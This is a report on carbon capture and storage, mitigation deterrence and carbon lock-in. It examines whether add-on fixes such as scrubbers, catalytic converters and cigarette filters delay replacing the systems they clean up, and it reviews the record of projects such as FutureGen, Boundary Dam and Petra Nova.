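# Carbon capture, mitigation deterrence and the parallel worry about AI safety fixes

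## What carbon capture, carbon removal and carbon lock-in are

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide (CO2) from the exhaust of a power plant or factory and storing it underground, so that the gas does not warm the climate. Most of the technologies involved have been used in industry for decades, but people still disagree about whether CCS does any good. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, calls CCS a "critical mitigation option" for cement and chemicals. *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?* (Gabbatiss, 2026) quotes critics who call CCS a "dangerous distraction" and argue that fossil fuel companies back it to delay the move to clean energy.

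The two verdicts are partly about different uses of capture. Much of the CO2 from a cement works comes from a chemical reaction in the limestone rather than from fuel, so it would escape even if the works ran on clean electricity. Capture is one of the few ways to stop it. Coal and gas power stations differ because wind and solar power can often replace them. The critics mainly worry that an owner who can clean up the exhaust, or promise to clean it up later, has less reason to close the plant. Some critics of artificial intelligence now raise a similar objection to the safety measures that developers add to AI systems.

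### How carbon capture and storage works

At the plant, the exhaust passes through a liquid solvent that binds CO2 and lets the nitrogen through. Operators then heat the solvent or change the pressure to release fairly pure CO2, and reuse the solvent. Compressors turn the gas into a liquid, which a pipeline or vehicle carries to the storage site. Pumps there inject it deep into porous rock, such as a depleted oil field or a saline aquifer (a layer of rock that holds salty water).

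Carbon capture takes energy. CO2 makes up only a small part of the exhaust, which is mostly nitrogen, so the solvent has to bind it strongly, and breaking that bond takes heat. Compressing the CO2 takes additional energy. A power station usually supplies both from its own output, so it has to burn extra fuel to sell the same amount of electricity.

Because of the extra fuel, a plant captures more CO2 than it keeps out of the air. Suppose a plant emits 1 tonne of CO2 without capture and needs 20% more fuel with it, so it produces 1.2 tonnes. The capture rate is the share of this CO2 that the plant catches, and Gabbatiss reports a widespread view that projects should aim for at least 90%. At that rate, the plant stores 1.08 tonnes and emits 0.12. The owner can report 1.08 tonnes captured, but emissions have fallen by only 0.88 tonnes.

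Gabbatiss lists Marchetti (1977), *On geoengineering and the CO2 problem*, as the first proposal in the academic literature to capture CO2 to address climate change. Cesare Marchetti, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, wanted to collect the gas where fuel is burned or processed in bulk and pipe it to the Strait of Gibraltar. A current of dense Mediterranean water sinks into the Atlantic there and would carry the CO2 into the deep ocean. Marchetti estimated that the current could carry all of Europe's CO2 even in 2100.

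"First" needs qualifying, because an earlier memorandum with the same title and abstract, Marchetti's *On Geoengineering and the CO2 Problem* (1976), already cites a scheme by the economist William Nordhaus to pipe liquid CO2 to the sea floor. The memorandum also mentions storing CO2 in exhausted gas fields, but Marchetti doubted that they had enough room at a reasonable cost. Opinion has since shifted, and the IPCC puts the world's geological storage capacity at about 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. That is more than it expects will be needed this century to limit warming to 1.5°C, though some regions may run short.

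Marchetti's stated motive was that the CO2 problem might force restrictions on burning fossil fuels, and that technology should open new options "or at least keep old options open". Half a century later, it is still fair to say that CCS at a power station is meant to keep the option of burning fossil fuels open, and that its critics dislike it for this reason.

### Enhanced oil recovery

Oil companies originally put CO2 underground to help drive out oil that ordinary pumping leaves behind in ageing fields, a practice called enhanced oil recovery. Companies in the United States and Canada began using captured CO2 for this in the early 1970s.

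Enhanced oil recovery remains the main use of captured CO2. Gabbatiss reports that the 75 projects operating in February 2026 captured about 62 million tonnes a year, and about 45 million of that went into enhanced oil recovery. Most of the captured gas, about 49 million tonnes, came from fossil fuel processing rather than from chimneys. The main source was the purification of natural gas, where producers have to separate out the CO2 anyway. Selling it to an oil field improves the economics of the gas project.

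The climate effect of enhanced oil recovery is harder to calculate than that of plain storage. The injected CO2 can stay in the rock, but the recovered oil produces CO2 when burned. The net effect depends on how much oil each tonne of injected CO2 brings up, and on whether that oil replaces other oil or adds to the total. This matters when supporters cite the industry's long experience. The IPCC considers capture and injection mature in gas processing and enhanced oil recovery, but less mature in power, cement and chemicals. Most of the experience therefore comes from the oil and gas business, and little from the industries in which the IPCC calls CCS critical.

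### Capture and removal

CCS at a fossil fuel plant avoids an emission. Carbon removal, also called negative emissions, takes out CO2 that is already in the air and stores it durably. Planting forests is one way to do this. Two engineered methods figure largely in climate plans, and both borrow the storage end of CCS:

- Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS): crops absorb CO2 as they grow, a power plant burns them, and the operator captures and stores the CO2.
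- Direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS): machines filter CO2 out of ordinary air, and the operator stores it.

These similar names often cause confusion, so the table follows one tonne of CO2 through each process. It assumes that both power plants with capture catch 90% of their CO2, and it leaves out emissions from extra fuel, farming, transport and running the machines.

| Process | Where the carbon starts | Where it ends up | Change in the air's CO2 |
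|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant without capture | Underground, in coal | 1 tonne in the air | +1 tonne |
| Coal plant with CCS | Underground, in coal | 0.9 tonnes in storage, 0.1 in the air | +0.1 tonnes |
| BECCS | In the air, then in a crop | 0.9 tonnes in storage, 0.1 back in the air | −0.9 tonnes |
| DACCS | In the air | 1 tonne in storage | −1 tonne |

Even perfect capture at a coal plant would only bring the table's last column to zero. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, the glossary to its 2022 report on cutting emissions, likewise says that CCS alone "does not remove CO2 from the atmosphere". A BECCS plant earns its minus sign in the table only if the emissions from growing, drying and shipping the crop do not cancel out the CO2 it stores. Air is only about 0.04% CO2 by volume, so a DACCS machine must process more than 1,500 tonnes of air to collect one tonne of CO2, even if it captures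 every molecule.

Capture has to happen at the chimney while the fuel burns, but removal can happen decades later and on another continent. Removal is therefore useful for sources such as aircraft, which cannot carry a capture plant. It also lets a government justify an emission today by planning a removal for 2070. The worry that such plans weaken present emission cuts is called mitigation deterrence.

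Systems Change Lab's *The role of carbon removal in climate mitigation* gives reasons why a tonne of CO2 emitted and a tonne removed are not interchangeable in practice, although they cancel on paper. CO2 does damage while it is in the air, and some of that damage is permanent. Removal also competes for land, water and clean energy, and nobody yet knows which methods will work on a large scale.

### Carbon budgets, net zero and overshoot

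CO2 stays in the air so long that warming depends more on total emissions over time than on any one year's. A carbon budget is how much more CO2 humanity can emit, after subtracting removals, and still have a given chance of keeping warming below a given limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 gigatonnes (Gt), or 150 billion tonnes. It projects emissions of 43.3 Gt from fossil fuels and land use in 2026. At that rate, the budget would last less than four years.

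That figure depends on the method used and on how much risk one accepts. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 Gt for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and 30 Gt for an 83% chance.

Net zero means that removals balance emissions over a given period. The running total then stops growing, so net zero is the point at which a budget is either kept or broken. Some emissions, called residual emissions, will probably continue even then, from cement, aviation and other activities that are hard to clean up. In the IPCC's modelled pathways, residual emissions at net zero are 5 to 16 Gt a year, balanced by removals elsewhere.

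The amount of emissions that counts as residual depends partly on a judgement about cost, which changes as alternatives get cheaper. The supply of carbon removal is less flexible because so little exists. The Global Carbon Project calculates that current removal, excluding forests and other conventional methods, offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year. That is about 2 million tonnes, compared with the billions of tonnes in the models.

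If net emissions fall in a straight line from 43.3 Gt a year to zero, the total emitted on the way down is half of 43.3 Gt times the number of years. To stay within the 150 Gt budget, the world would have to reach net zero in about seven years. If it takes 24 years, until 2050, the total is roughly 520 Gt, which is 370 Gt over the budget.

Now suppose that residual emissions in 2050 are 10 Gt a year. Removal of 10 Gt a year gives net zero, and warming more or less stops, but at a level above 1.5°C. Bringing the temperature down again takes more removal than that. At 20 Gt a year, the air would lose a net 10 Gt annually, and working off the excess would take 37 years, until 2087. With residual emissions of 5 Gt instead of 10, the same machines and forests would finish in about 25 years. (The sum ignores methane and other gases, and it assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet as much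 as emitting one warms it.)

Overshoot means passing a temperature limit and coming back below it later. In most of the overshoot pathways the IPCC has assessed, it lasts from one decade to several. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. It advises keeping the overshoot as small as possible and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026).

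Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* describes how, with the "highest possible ambition", warming could still peak at 1.7°C around mid-century and then fall below 1.5°C. The 520 Gt in the straight-line example implies a similar peak, since it is close to the 525 Gt that the Global Carbon Project's 2025 edition allowed from January 2026 for a limit of 1.7°C. Any plan to return to 1.5°C now needs some large-scale removal, and how much depends on how fast emissions fall first.

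### Carbon lock-in

Carbon lock-in is the tendency of fossil fuel systems to persist because plants, institutions and habits reinforce one another. A coal-fired power station costs a lot to build and comparatively little to run, so its owner has good reason to keep it going for decades. A mine and a railway come to depend on it, the local council spends its taxes, and regulators write rules around the kind of plant they know. Households buy boilers and cars that suit the fuels on sale, which sustains demand and gives politicians a reason to keep those fuels cheap. Each part can change, but changing one is hard while the others stay the same. The IPCC warns that building more "unabated" fossil fuel plants, meaning plants without capture, will lock in further emissions. It also finds that CCS could allow fossil fuels to be used for longer and so reduce stranded assets, which are plants and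 reserves that lose their value before the end of their useful lives. It cites projections that limiting warming to about 2°C would leave $1–4 trillion in unburned fuel and stranded infrastructure between 2015 and 2050.

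## When improving an old technology delays its replacement

An add-on fix reduces a harm caused by an existing system but leaves the system in place. Examples include carbon capture, cigarette filters and catalytic converters in cars. Such fixes help the incumbent, meaning the firm, industry or technology that already dominates a market and gains from its continuation. For example, the owner of a plant that is about to become a stranded asset can make it less objectionable instead of closing it. If the harm was the main reason to replace the system, reducing it also weakens the case for replacement.

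### End-of-pipe treatment, modification and replacement

Gregory Unruh introduced the term carbon lock-in in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). In a sequel, *Escaping carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2002) sorted the ways of dealing with the problem by how much of the system they leave standing:

- End-of-pipe treatment cleans up the emissions and changes nothing else. On a coal power station, this means a device at the chimney.
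- A continuity approach changes some parts or processes but keeps the overall design. The station might get a more efficient boiler.
- A discontinuity approach replaces the system. The station closes, and wind farms and batteries take over.

Whether a measure counts as continuity or discontinuity depends on how the system is defined. An oil company would call the electric car discontinuity because it replaces the engine and the fuel supply, while a town planner might call it continuity because the roads and car parks stay as they are. In this report, the system is fossil fuel use, and structural change means replacing it or reducing dependence on it.

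Unruh also argued that a locked-in system is unlikely to create the conditions for its own replacement, and that the push will probably have to come from outside. Much of that outside pressure comes from people who object to the harm the system does. If Unruh is right, a fix that satisfies them by removing the pollution could also remove the pressure needed to replace the system.

### When a fix lengthens a plant's life

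A fix sometimes delays replacement. Suppose an old power station costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run, and the government charges it another $40 for its pollution. A new, clean plant would cost $60, including construction. The old station costs its owner $70, so the owner replaces it. Now suppose a device can remove 90% of the pollution for $15. The old station then costs $49 ($30 to run, $15 for the device and $4 for the remaining pollution), so the owner keeps it open.

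At other prices, the same device does not delay the old station's replacement. If the pollution charge is only $20, the old station costs $50 without the device and would have stayed open anyway, so the device just makes it cleaner. If a new plant costs $45, the old station closes with or without the device.

Even a fix that extends a plant's life can reduce the total harm. With a device that removes 90% of its pollution, a station could run for 100 years before it emitted as much as it would in ten years without the device. With 50% removal, it would reach that total after 20 years. The best outcome is to install the device and still close the station after ten years. With 90% removal, it would then emit only as much as it would in one year at the full rate.

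This sum covers only the pollutant that the device removes. Mining damage, or a gas that passes through the device, continues at the full rate for every additional year. The sum also holds only if the owner installs the device. If the owner wins permission to stay open by promising to install it later, and never does, the additional years add pollution with no reduction to offset it.

### Why companies and governments prefer end-of-pipe treatment

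An owner has already paid for the old plant, its grid connection and its staff's training. End-of-pipe treatment preserves the value of these investments, while replacement writes off much of it. The cost of a treatment device is also fairly predictable, and customers notice no difference in what they buy.

Governments have their own reasons to prefer improving old plants to replacing them. An official can order a few hundred plants to install a device and then measure their emissions. Replacing the plants means finding new supplies, compensating mining towns and rewriting market rules, and the people who would lose from this know they would. Foray and Grubler (1996) found that environmental policies had largely pushed industry to adopt incremental, end-of-pipe clean-up technologies.

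US law on sulphur pollution shows how the two sets of reasons can combine. Power companies could have cut their sulphur emissions by buying low-sulphur coal from the western states. But after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal plants had to remove a set percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned. This rule favoured scrubbers and protected the eastern mines that sold high-sulphur coal. Older plants faced looser limits, which gave their owners a reason to keep them running. The exemption for old plants delayed replacement more than the scrubber did, because owners could keep using a plant without paying for any fix.

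### The sailing ship effect

Incumbents can also defend an old technology by improving it. Some economists claim that an old technology improves faster when a new one threatens it, and call this the sailing ship effect. S. C. Gilfillan described the pattern in 1935 in a history of ship design, and W. H. Ward used the name in a 1967 article. By their account, builders of sailing ships responded to steam with larger and more efficient vessels, which kept sail in commercial use for decades.

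Hatton, an economist who has studied voyages to colonial Australia, cites a 1956 article by Gerald Graham which found that sailing ships had their greatest days between 1850 and 1875. Steam did not eclipse them until the 1880s. But their survival alone doesn't establish the sailing ship effect, which requires that shipbuilders improved sailing ships because of steam, and not because iron had become cheaper or trade was growing.

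Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposed model cases, the sailing ship and an old process for making alkali (a raw material for soap and glass), and found the effect in neither. Howells concluded that the effect is probably rare if it occurs at all, and that people see it in history because they know the cases only superficially. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, added that sailing ships were modernised before steamships were effective competitors, so competition from steam can hardly have caused the changes.

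Later work has reopened the question. *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) compared the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. A standard linear test found no sign that changes in either type helped to predict later changes in the other. The p-values for the two directions were 0.47 and 0.61, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A non-linear model of the same fleet did find that one technology led and the other followed. *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) concluded from a new statistical analysis that the effect did occur in the original case. Because the answer depends on the statistical method, the case is weak evidence for a general law.

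Newer evidence comes from the car industry, where the threat to combustion engines came partly from regulators. California adopted a rule in 1990 that required carmakers to sell some zero-emission vehicles. In *The legend about sailing ship effects*, Sick, Nienaber and colleagues (2016) counted 62,422 car propulsion inventions that companies sought to patent between 1985 and 2012. The combustion engine's share fell from over 90% in 1985 to about 60% in the mid-1990s, then stayed between 60% and 70% until 2008, while the share for battery cars dropped from nearly 40% to about 20%. By 2010, battery cars accounted for a larger share of the inventions than combustion engines did.

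Sick and colleagues read this as a temporary sailing ship effect from 1995 to 2008. But patents cannot show motive, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not cleanly separate a response to electric cars from the influence of fuel prices and emission rules. They also counted hybrids, which contain a combustion engine, as new technology, so some of the shift away from battery cars was a shift towards hybrids.

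The study does answer another of Howells's objections, that investing in a declining technology would be irrational for a firm. A carmaker with engine factories, trained mechanics and loyal customers earns more from a slightly better engine than from an electric car that few people want yet. Improving the engine can therefore be rational for each firm, even if the industry as a whole changes late.

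Sick and colleagues then advised governments against favouring electric cars alone, partly because they expected these cars to have only a small market share for decades. That forecast proved wrong within ten years. In 2024, electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide. The case for improving an old technology often depends on a forecast that the new one will spread slowly.

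The worry that add-on fixes delay replacement applies even without the sailing ship effect. In the power station example, the device kept the old plant open whatever its inventor's motives were. The effect would make the worry more serious, because pressure to replace a technology would also tend to produce the improvements that keep it in use.

### Technological fixes

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known case for solving social problems with technology. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), he argued that social problems exist because many people behave in ways society finds unacceptable, and that persuading them all to change is slow and uncertain. A technological fix either removes the problem without changing people's attitudes or makes it easier to solve. One of his examples, taken from the consumer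 advocate Ralph Nader, was that safer cars would probably reduce road deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving.

A technological fix need not be an add-on fix. Weinberg hoped that cheap nuclear power would run electric cars and end the pollution from burning fossil fuels, which would have been a large structural change. He wanted to leave people's habits alone, and a new technology can replace an entire industry without changing them.

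Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to "replace one social problem with another". He thought they would never make social reform unnecessary, but would allow more time for it. Much of the later argument about carbon capture concerns this last point, because the extra time only helps if somebody uses it for reform.

Weinberg's own treatment of water shortages shows how the promise of a technical fix can delay other action. Reformers wanted Californians to use less water. Weinberg sympathised, but asked what right anyone had to deny people green lawns and swimming pools if there was an alternative. His alternative was nuclear desalination, and in 1966 he had "little doubt" that huge plants would spring up on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He was using a forecast to argue against asking people to save water, and nuclear desalination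 never spread on the scale he predicted.

The phrase has since become an insult. The philosopher Arne Naess argued that enthusiasm for such fixes favours current ways of life and economic interests, and that people who rely on them define problems too narrowly and underestimate the side effects (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). In *The political economy of technical fixes*, Markusson, Gjefsen and colleagues separate this kind of objection, which is about power, from the practical objection that fixes often fail. They add that promising a fix has practical and political effects, whether or not anyone builds it.

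Markusson and colleagues also cite the historian Timothy LeCain, who classified fixes by whether they transform a pollutant, move it elsewhere or delay its effects. A tall chimney moves sulphur to forests elsewhere. Carbon capture moves CO2 into rock, and enhanced oil recovery turns it into a product that oil companies buy. All of these fixes can achieve their narrow aims while preserving the practice that caused the problem.

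In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can fix. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read:

- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to the solution. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the pupil and the school.
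- People must be able to judge the results by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria. Doctors can count cases of a disease, but educators have disagreed for a century about which reading methods work.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines had one two centuries ago, long before scientists understood why they worked.

The rules indicate only how likely technical progress is. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting them is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Chance always plays a part, and Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard device to build on. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising research.

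Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change and, according to Hill in *Three rules for technological fixes*, concluded that research on capturing CO2 from the air would be more productive than research on low-emission energy. Pease (2009), in *How Might We Cool The Earth?*, also saw a political advantage in air capture because it would not need the cooperation of coal plant owners.

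Later events have counted against this advice. Solar and wind power have become cheap and common, while air capture still removes very little CO2. An air capture machine does contain the cause and effect, and anyone can weigh the CO2 it collects. But the rules leave out cost and the question of who will pay for a machine whose only product is cleaner air. They also don't cover what happens to the old technology while people wait for the fix.

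### Scrubbers, catalytic converters and cigarette filters

A sulphur scrubber sprays a mix of water and crushed limestone into a coal plant's exhaust. The limestone reacts with sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, to form gypsum. A good scrubber removes more than 90% of the sulphur dioxide.

American power plants emitted about 16 million short tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and about 10 million in 2005, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, even though coal-fired generation rose by about a quarter. Scrubbers contributed to the drop, as did low-sulphur coal, which many owners bought after a 1990 law let them choose how to cut emissions. Emissions had fallen below 1 million tons by 2020, but by then coal-fired generation had also dropped by more than half, mainly because of cheap gas and renewable power.

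The fix worked for sulphur but did nothing about CO2, and the limestone reaction even releases a little. CO2 emissions from US power generation rose by about a third between 1990 and 2005. Growing demand for electricity explains much of that rise, and nobody can say exactly how many coal plants would have closed earlier without scrubbers. Still, a coal plant that no longer causes acid rain is easier to defend, and it emits more CO2 every year it stays open.

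The catalytic converter is an even stronger argument for fixes. Exhaust gases flow over a thin coating of platinum and similar metals, which turns carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides into CO2, water and nitrogen. US carmakers began fitting converters widely in 1975. Lead ruins the coating, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol, and the converter also helped end the use of lead, a poisonous additive.

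The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than cars from 1970, thanks to catalytic converters, better engine controls and cleaner fuel. Americans drove about three times as many miles in 2019 as in 1970, but three times the miles at 1% of the emissions per mile is still only 3% of the original pollution. No electric car of the 1970s could have replaced the family car, so the converter did little to delay a replacement at first. That changed later, as cleaner exhaust made petrol cars more acceptable in cities without reducing their CO2 emissions.

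Cigarette filters had a very different result. After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies advertised filters as protection. The share of US cigarettes with filters rose from under 1% in 1950 to about half by 1960, and later to nearly all. Smoking-machine tests seemed to confirm the benefit, with the average tar yield falling from about 22 milligrams per cigarette in 1968 to 12 in 1998.

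People smoke cigarettes differently from the machines that test them. Many filters have tiny holes that dilute the smoke with air, and smokers cover these with their lips or fingers. Smokers also take deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they are used to. They would do this even if they knew the filter was useless, so it differs from risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. The US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. It also found that many smokers had switched to low-tar brands out of concern for their health.

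Some of those smokers might otherwise have quit, which would have protected them far better, but it is uncertain how many. US cigarette consumption per adult kept rising until 1963, by which time most cigarettes had filters, but advertising and habit were also pushing it up. Filters did not prevent the long decline that began after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, even as they spread further, though they may have slowed it.

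### Four questions to ask of a fix

These cases and the power station example suggest four questions for judging whether a fix is likely to do more good than harm:

1. Does the fix work at scale? A 90% cut can make up for a much longer life, while a 10% cut cannot. The measurement has to come from real use, because the smoking machine gave the wrong answer for decades.
2. Is the fix deployed or only promised? A promised fix can weaken the pressure for change immediately, but it reduces no harm until somebody installs it.
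3. Is a substitute available? If nothing can replace the old system yet, a fix has little to delay. The answer can change within a plant's lifetime, as it did for coal and for petrol cars.
4. Does the fix raise total use of the system? More use can cancel part of the benefit, and it increases every harm that the fix does not address.

| Fix | Works at scale? | Deployed? | Substitute available? | Total use of the system |
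|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur scrubber | Yes for sulphur, no for CO2 | Yes, but many older plants went without | Low-sulphur coal early on; gas, wind and solar later | US coal power rose until 2007, then fell; scrubbers' share in this is unclear |
| Catalytic converter | Yes for the targeted gases, no for CO2 | Yes, on new petrol cars | Hardly any until the 2010s | US driving tripled from 1970 to 2019, mostly for other reasons |
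| Cigarette filter | No | Yes, on nearly all cigarettes | Yes, quitting | US smoking per adult rose until 1963, then fell; filters' share in this is unclear |
| Nuclear desalination, as Weinberg proposed it | Unproven at the scale proposed | No, mostly promised | Yes, using less water | Unknown |

The last column is the weakest because it records what happened after people adopted a fix, whether or not the fix caused it. Identifying the fix's effect would require comparing similar places with and without it, which is hard because scrubbers, converters and filters all spread through whole countries within a few decades.

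## What carbon capture promised and what has been built

Two decades of promises about carbon capture can be checked against how much has been built and whether it works at scale. Most of the early promises concerned coal. "Clean coal" originally meant plants that emitted less sulphur and soot, but in the early 2000s it came to mean plants that would also capture their CO2. An American coal industry group spent tens of millions of dollars advertising clean coal during the 2008 election campaign. That same year, the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial economies, backed launching 20 large demonstration projects by 2010. The European Union wanted up to 12 demonstration plants running by 2015. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, called for 100 projects worldwide by 2020.

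The European programme produced no carbon capture plants. The British government held two competitions for £1 billion of support and cancelled both, in 2011 and 2015. Gabbatiss notes that by 2020 the IEA itself was describing the history of carbon capture as "largely" one of "unmet expectations".

### FutureGen and the American coal programme

The George W. Bush administration announced FutureGen in 2003 as a coal plant with almost no emissions. It would turn coal into gas, separate out hydrogen to make electricity, and store the CO2 in a saline aquifer. The government would pay 76% of the cost and an alliance of companies the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FutureGen Carbon Capture and Sequestration Project*, the estimated cost rose from $950 million to $1.8 billion, and the Department of Energy pulled out in 2008. The department then proposed to support carbon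 capture at several plants instead. It aimed to commercialise the technology by 2015, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Cancels Clean Coal Plant*.

The Obama administration revived the project in 2010 as FutureGen 2.0. Engineers would now refit an old power station in Meredosia, Illinois, to burn coal in oxygen instead of air, with a target of capturing 90% of the CO2. Without nitrogen, the exhaust is mostly CO2 and water vapour, so the CO2 is much easier to separate. But the station's owner closed it, saying it could not afford to comply with new rules on sulphur and nitrogen pollution, and the alliance had to negotiate to buy parts of the site. The estimated cost rose again, from $1.3 billion to $1.65 billion.

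Congress set aside almost $1 billion for the project in the 2009 economic stimulus, to be spent by September 2015. By October 2013 the alliance had spent 7.4% of it. The department stopped the project in February 2015 because too little time was left. It had invested about $202 million by then, according to Fortune's *As the feds pull out dreams of clean coal fade* (2015).

FutureGen was typical. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending, reviewed the department's demonstration projects in *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021). The department had selected eight coal projects since 2009 and spent nearly $684 million on them, but only one plant, Petra Nova in Texas, went into operation. Officials and developers mainly blamed cheap natural gas, which made coal power unattractive with or without capture, and the absence of a federal price on CO2.

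The GAO also blamed the department's management. Officials negotiated the coal agreements in less than three months, compared with up to a year for industrial projects, because they wanted to spend stimulus money quickly. Senior leaders then overrode spending limits for projects that had missed their milestones. The department spent nearly $472 million on designing four facilities that were never built, almost $300 million more than it had planned for the design stages.

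Industrial projects did better. Developers completed two of the three that the department selected, and both were still running in 2021. One captures CO2 at a hydrogen plant in Texas and the other at an ethanol plant in Illinois. Fermentation gives off nearly pure CO2, so an ethanol producer avoids most of the work of separating it from nitrogen. The results therefore support capture at some factories more than at power stations.

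### Kemper, Boundary Dam and Petra Nova

Mississippi Power planned a new design for its Kemper plant that would gasify lignite, a soft, wet coal, and capture about 65% of the CO2. That would have cut the plant's emissions to roughly those of a gas-fired station. Construction ran years late and the cost about tripled. In 2017 the company gave up on gasification, and the plant now runs on natural gas without capture.

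Engineers at Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan, Canada, took a simpler approach, rebuilding one existing coal unit and adding a solvent-based capture plant. It opened in 2014 as the first commercial-scale operation of its kind, according to BloombergNEF's *FutureGen's Demise Shows Carbon Capture for Coal Faces Woes*. SaskPower, the provincial utility, expected to capture 90% of the unit's CO2, or 1 million tonnes a year. Faults in the solvent system and later in a compressor kept the total to roughly 6 million tonnes in ten years. In 2018 SaskPower decided not to fit capture to two neighbouring units because gas power was cheaper.

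Petra Nova treated part of the exhaust from one unit of a large coal station near Houston. S&P Global (2021) reported that the capture plant met its efficiency target when it ran, but ran on far fewer days than planned. Over its first three years it captured about 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 instead of 4.2 million. Its owners made money by piping the CO2 to an oil field, so when the oil price collapsed in 2020 they shut the capture plant down, while the coal unit kept running. JX Nippon, a Japanese oil company, bought out its American partner and restarted capture in September 2023.

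| Project | Planned capture | Cost | Result | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureGen 2.0, Illinois | 90% | Estimated at $1.65 billion | No plant; about $202 million of federal money spent | Cancelled in 2015 |
| Kemper, Mississippi | About 65% | Estimated at $2.4 billion, rose to about $7.5 billion | No commercial capture | Burns natural gas without capture |
| Boundary Dam 3, Saskatchewan | 90%, or 1 million tonnes a year | About C$1.5 billion | About 6 million tonnes in ten years | Operating |
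| Petra Nova, Texas | 90% of a side stream, or 1.4 million tonnes a year | About $1 billion | About 3.5 million tonnes in three years, then a three-year closure | Operating |

Boundary Dam and Petra Nova showed that a solvent plant can remove CO2 from coal exhaust at commercial scale, but not that a power company can do it reliably and at a price that others will pay. After FutureGen ended, Jeffrey Price, who had written on incentives for the IEA, blamed the size of the projects: "It’s not like putting some solar panels on someone’s house." A solar manufacturer makes millions of identical panels and can improve the next batch, while the builders of a capture plant may get one attempt in a decade.

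### What is operating in 2026

The 75 projects that the IEA counted in February 2026 can capture about 62 million tonnes of CO2 a year, less than 0.2% of the world's fossil emissions. The United States has the most capacity, at 26.8 million tonnes, followed by Brazil with 14.2 million, Canada with 10 million and China with 7 million. Only seven coal plants have carbon capture: five in China, one in the United States and one in Canada.

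Other counts differ somewhat. The IEA's *CCUS Projects Database* covers projects with an announced capacity above 100,000 tonnes a year (the "U" stands for utilisation, the sale or use of the gas). The Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, counts 113 commercial facilities with a capacity of 68 million tonnes and another 56 million tonnes under construction, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Küresel karbon yakalama kapasitesi 100 milyon ton eşiğine yaklaşıyor*.

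In 2014, 22 projects were operating or under construction, with a promised total of 40 million tonnes a year. The institute's comparable total for 2026 is 124 million tonnes, so capacity on this measure has roughly tripled in twelve years. Some of the recent growth in the IEA's figures, however, does not come from new projects. *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) attributes the increase in South America to data on an existing Brazilian project that earlier editions had left out.

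Capacity is what a plant could capture in a year at full output. *The London Register of Subsurface CO₂ Storage* (Gao and Krevor, 2025) is the primary source for the amount actually stored. Compiled by two researchers at Imperial College London, it combines operators' reports with public records, and the assurance company DNV checked the quality of the data. It gives a total of 383 million tonnes for 1996 to 2024, with incomplete data for 2024. Nelder (2026), a critic of the technology, points out in *NN#4* that this is about 1% of one year's energy emissions.

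Most of the 383 million tonnes of CO2 was never in the atmosphere, although Imperial College's own announcement, *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30* (Li and Levey), describes it as having been removed from there. The total also includes CO2 used for enhanced oil recovery, according to a footnote in *383 million tonnes of CO2 permanently stored underground, a new report shows* (Clarke, 2025).

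Storage has still grown. The projects stored less than 3 million tonnes a year in total before 2008, and a record 45.2 million in 2023. More than a third of the 2023 total came from two oil fields, one off Brazil and one in the United States. Samuel Krevor, who directs the register and holds a fellowship partly funded by Shell, concludes that the technology is on track to reach the necessary scale in time. The announcement puts that scale at a billion tonnes or more a year by 2050.

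The register's growth rate doesn't yet support this. Annual storage has grown by an average of 9.2% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 45.2 million tonnes in 2023 to about 490 million tonnes in 2050 and reach a billion around 2058. Reaching a billion by 2050 would take growth of about 12% every year. Storage grew by 23% in 2023, but a few large projects can produce a jump like that in any one year.

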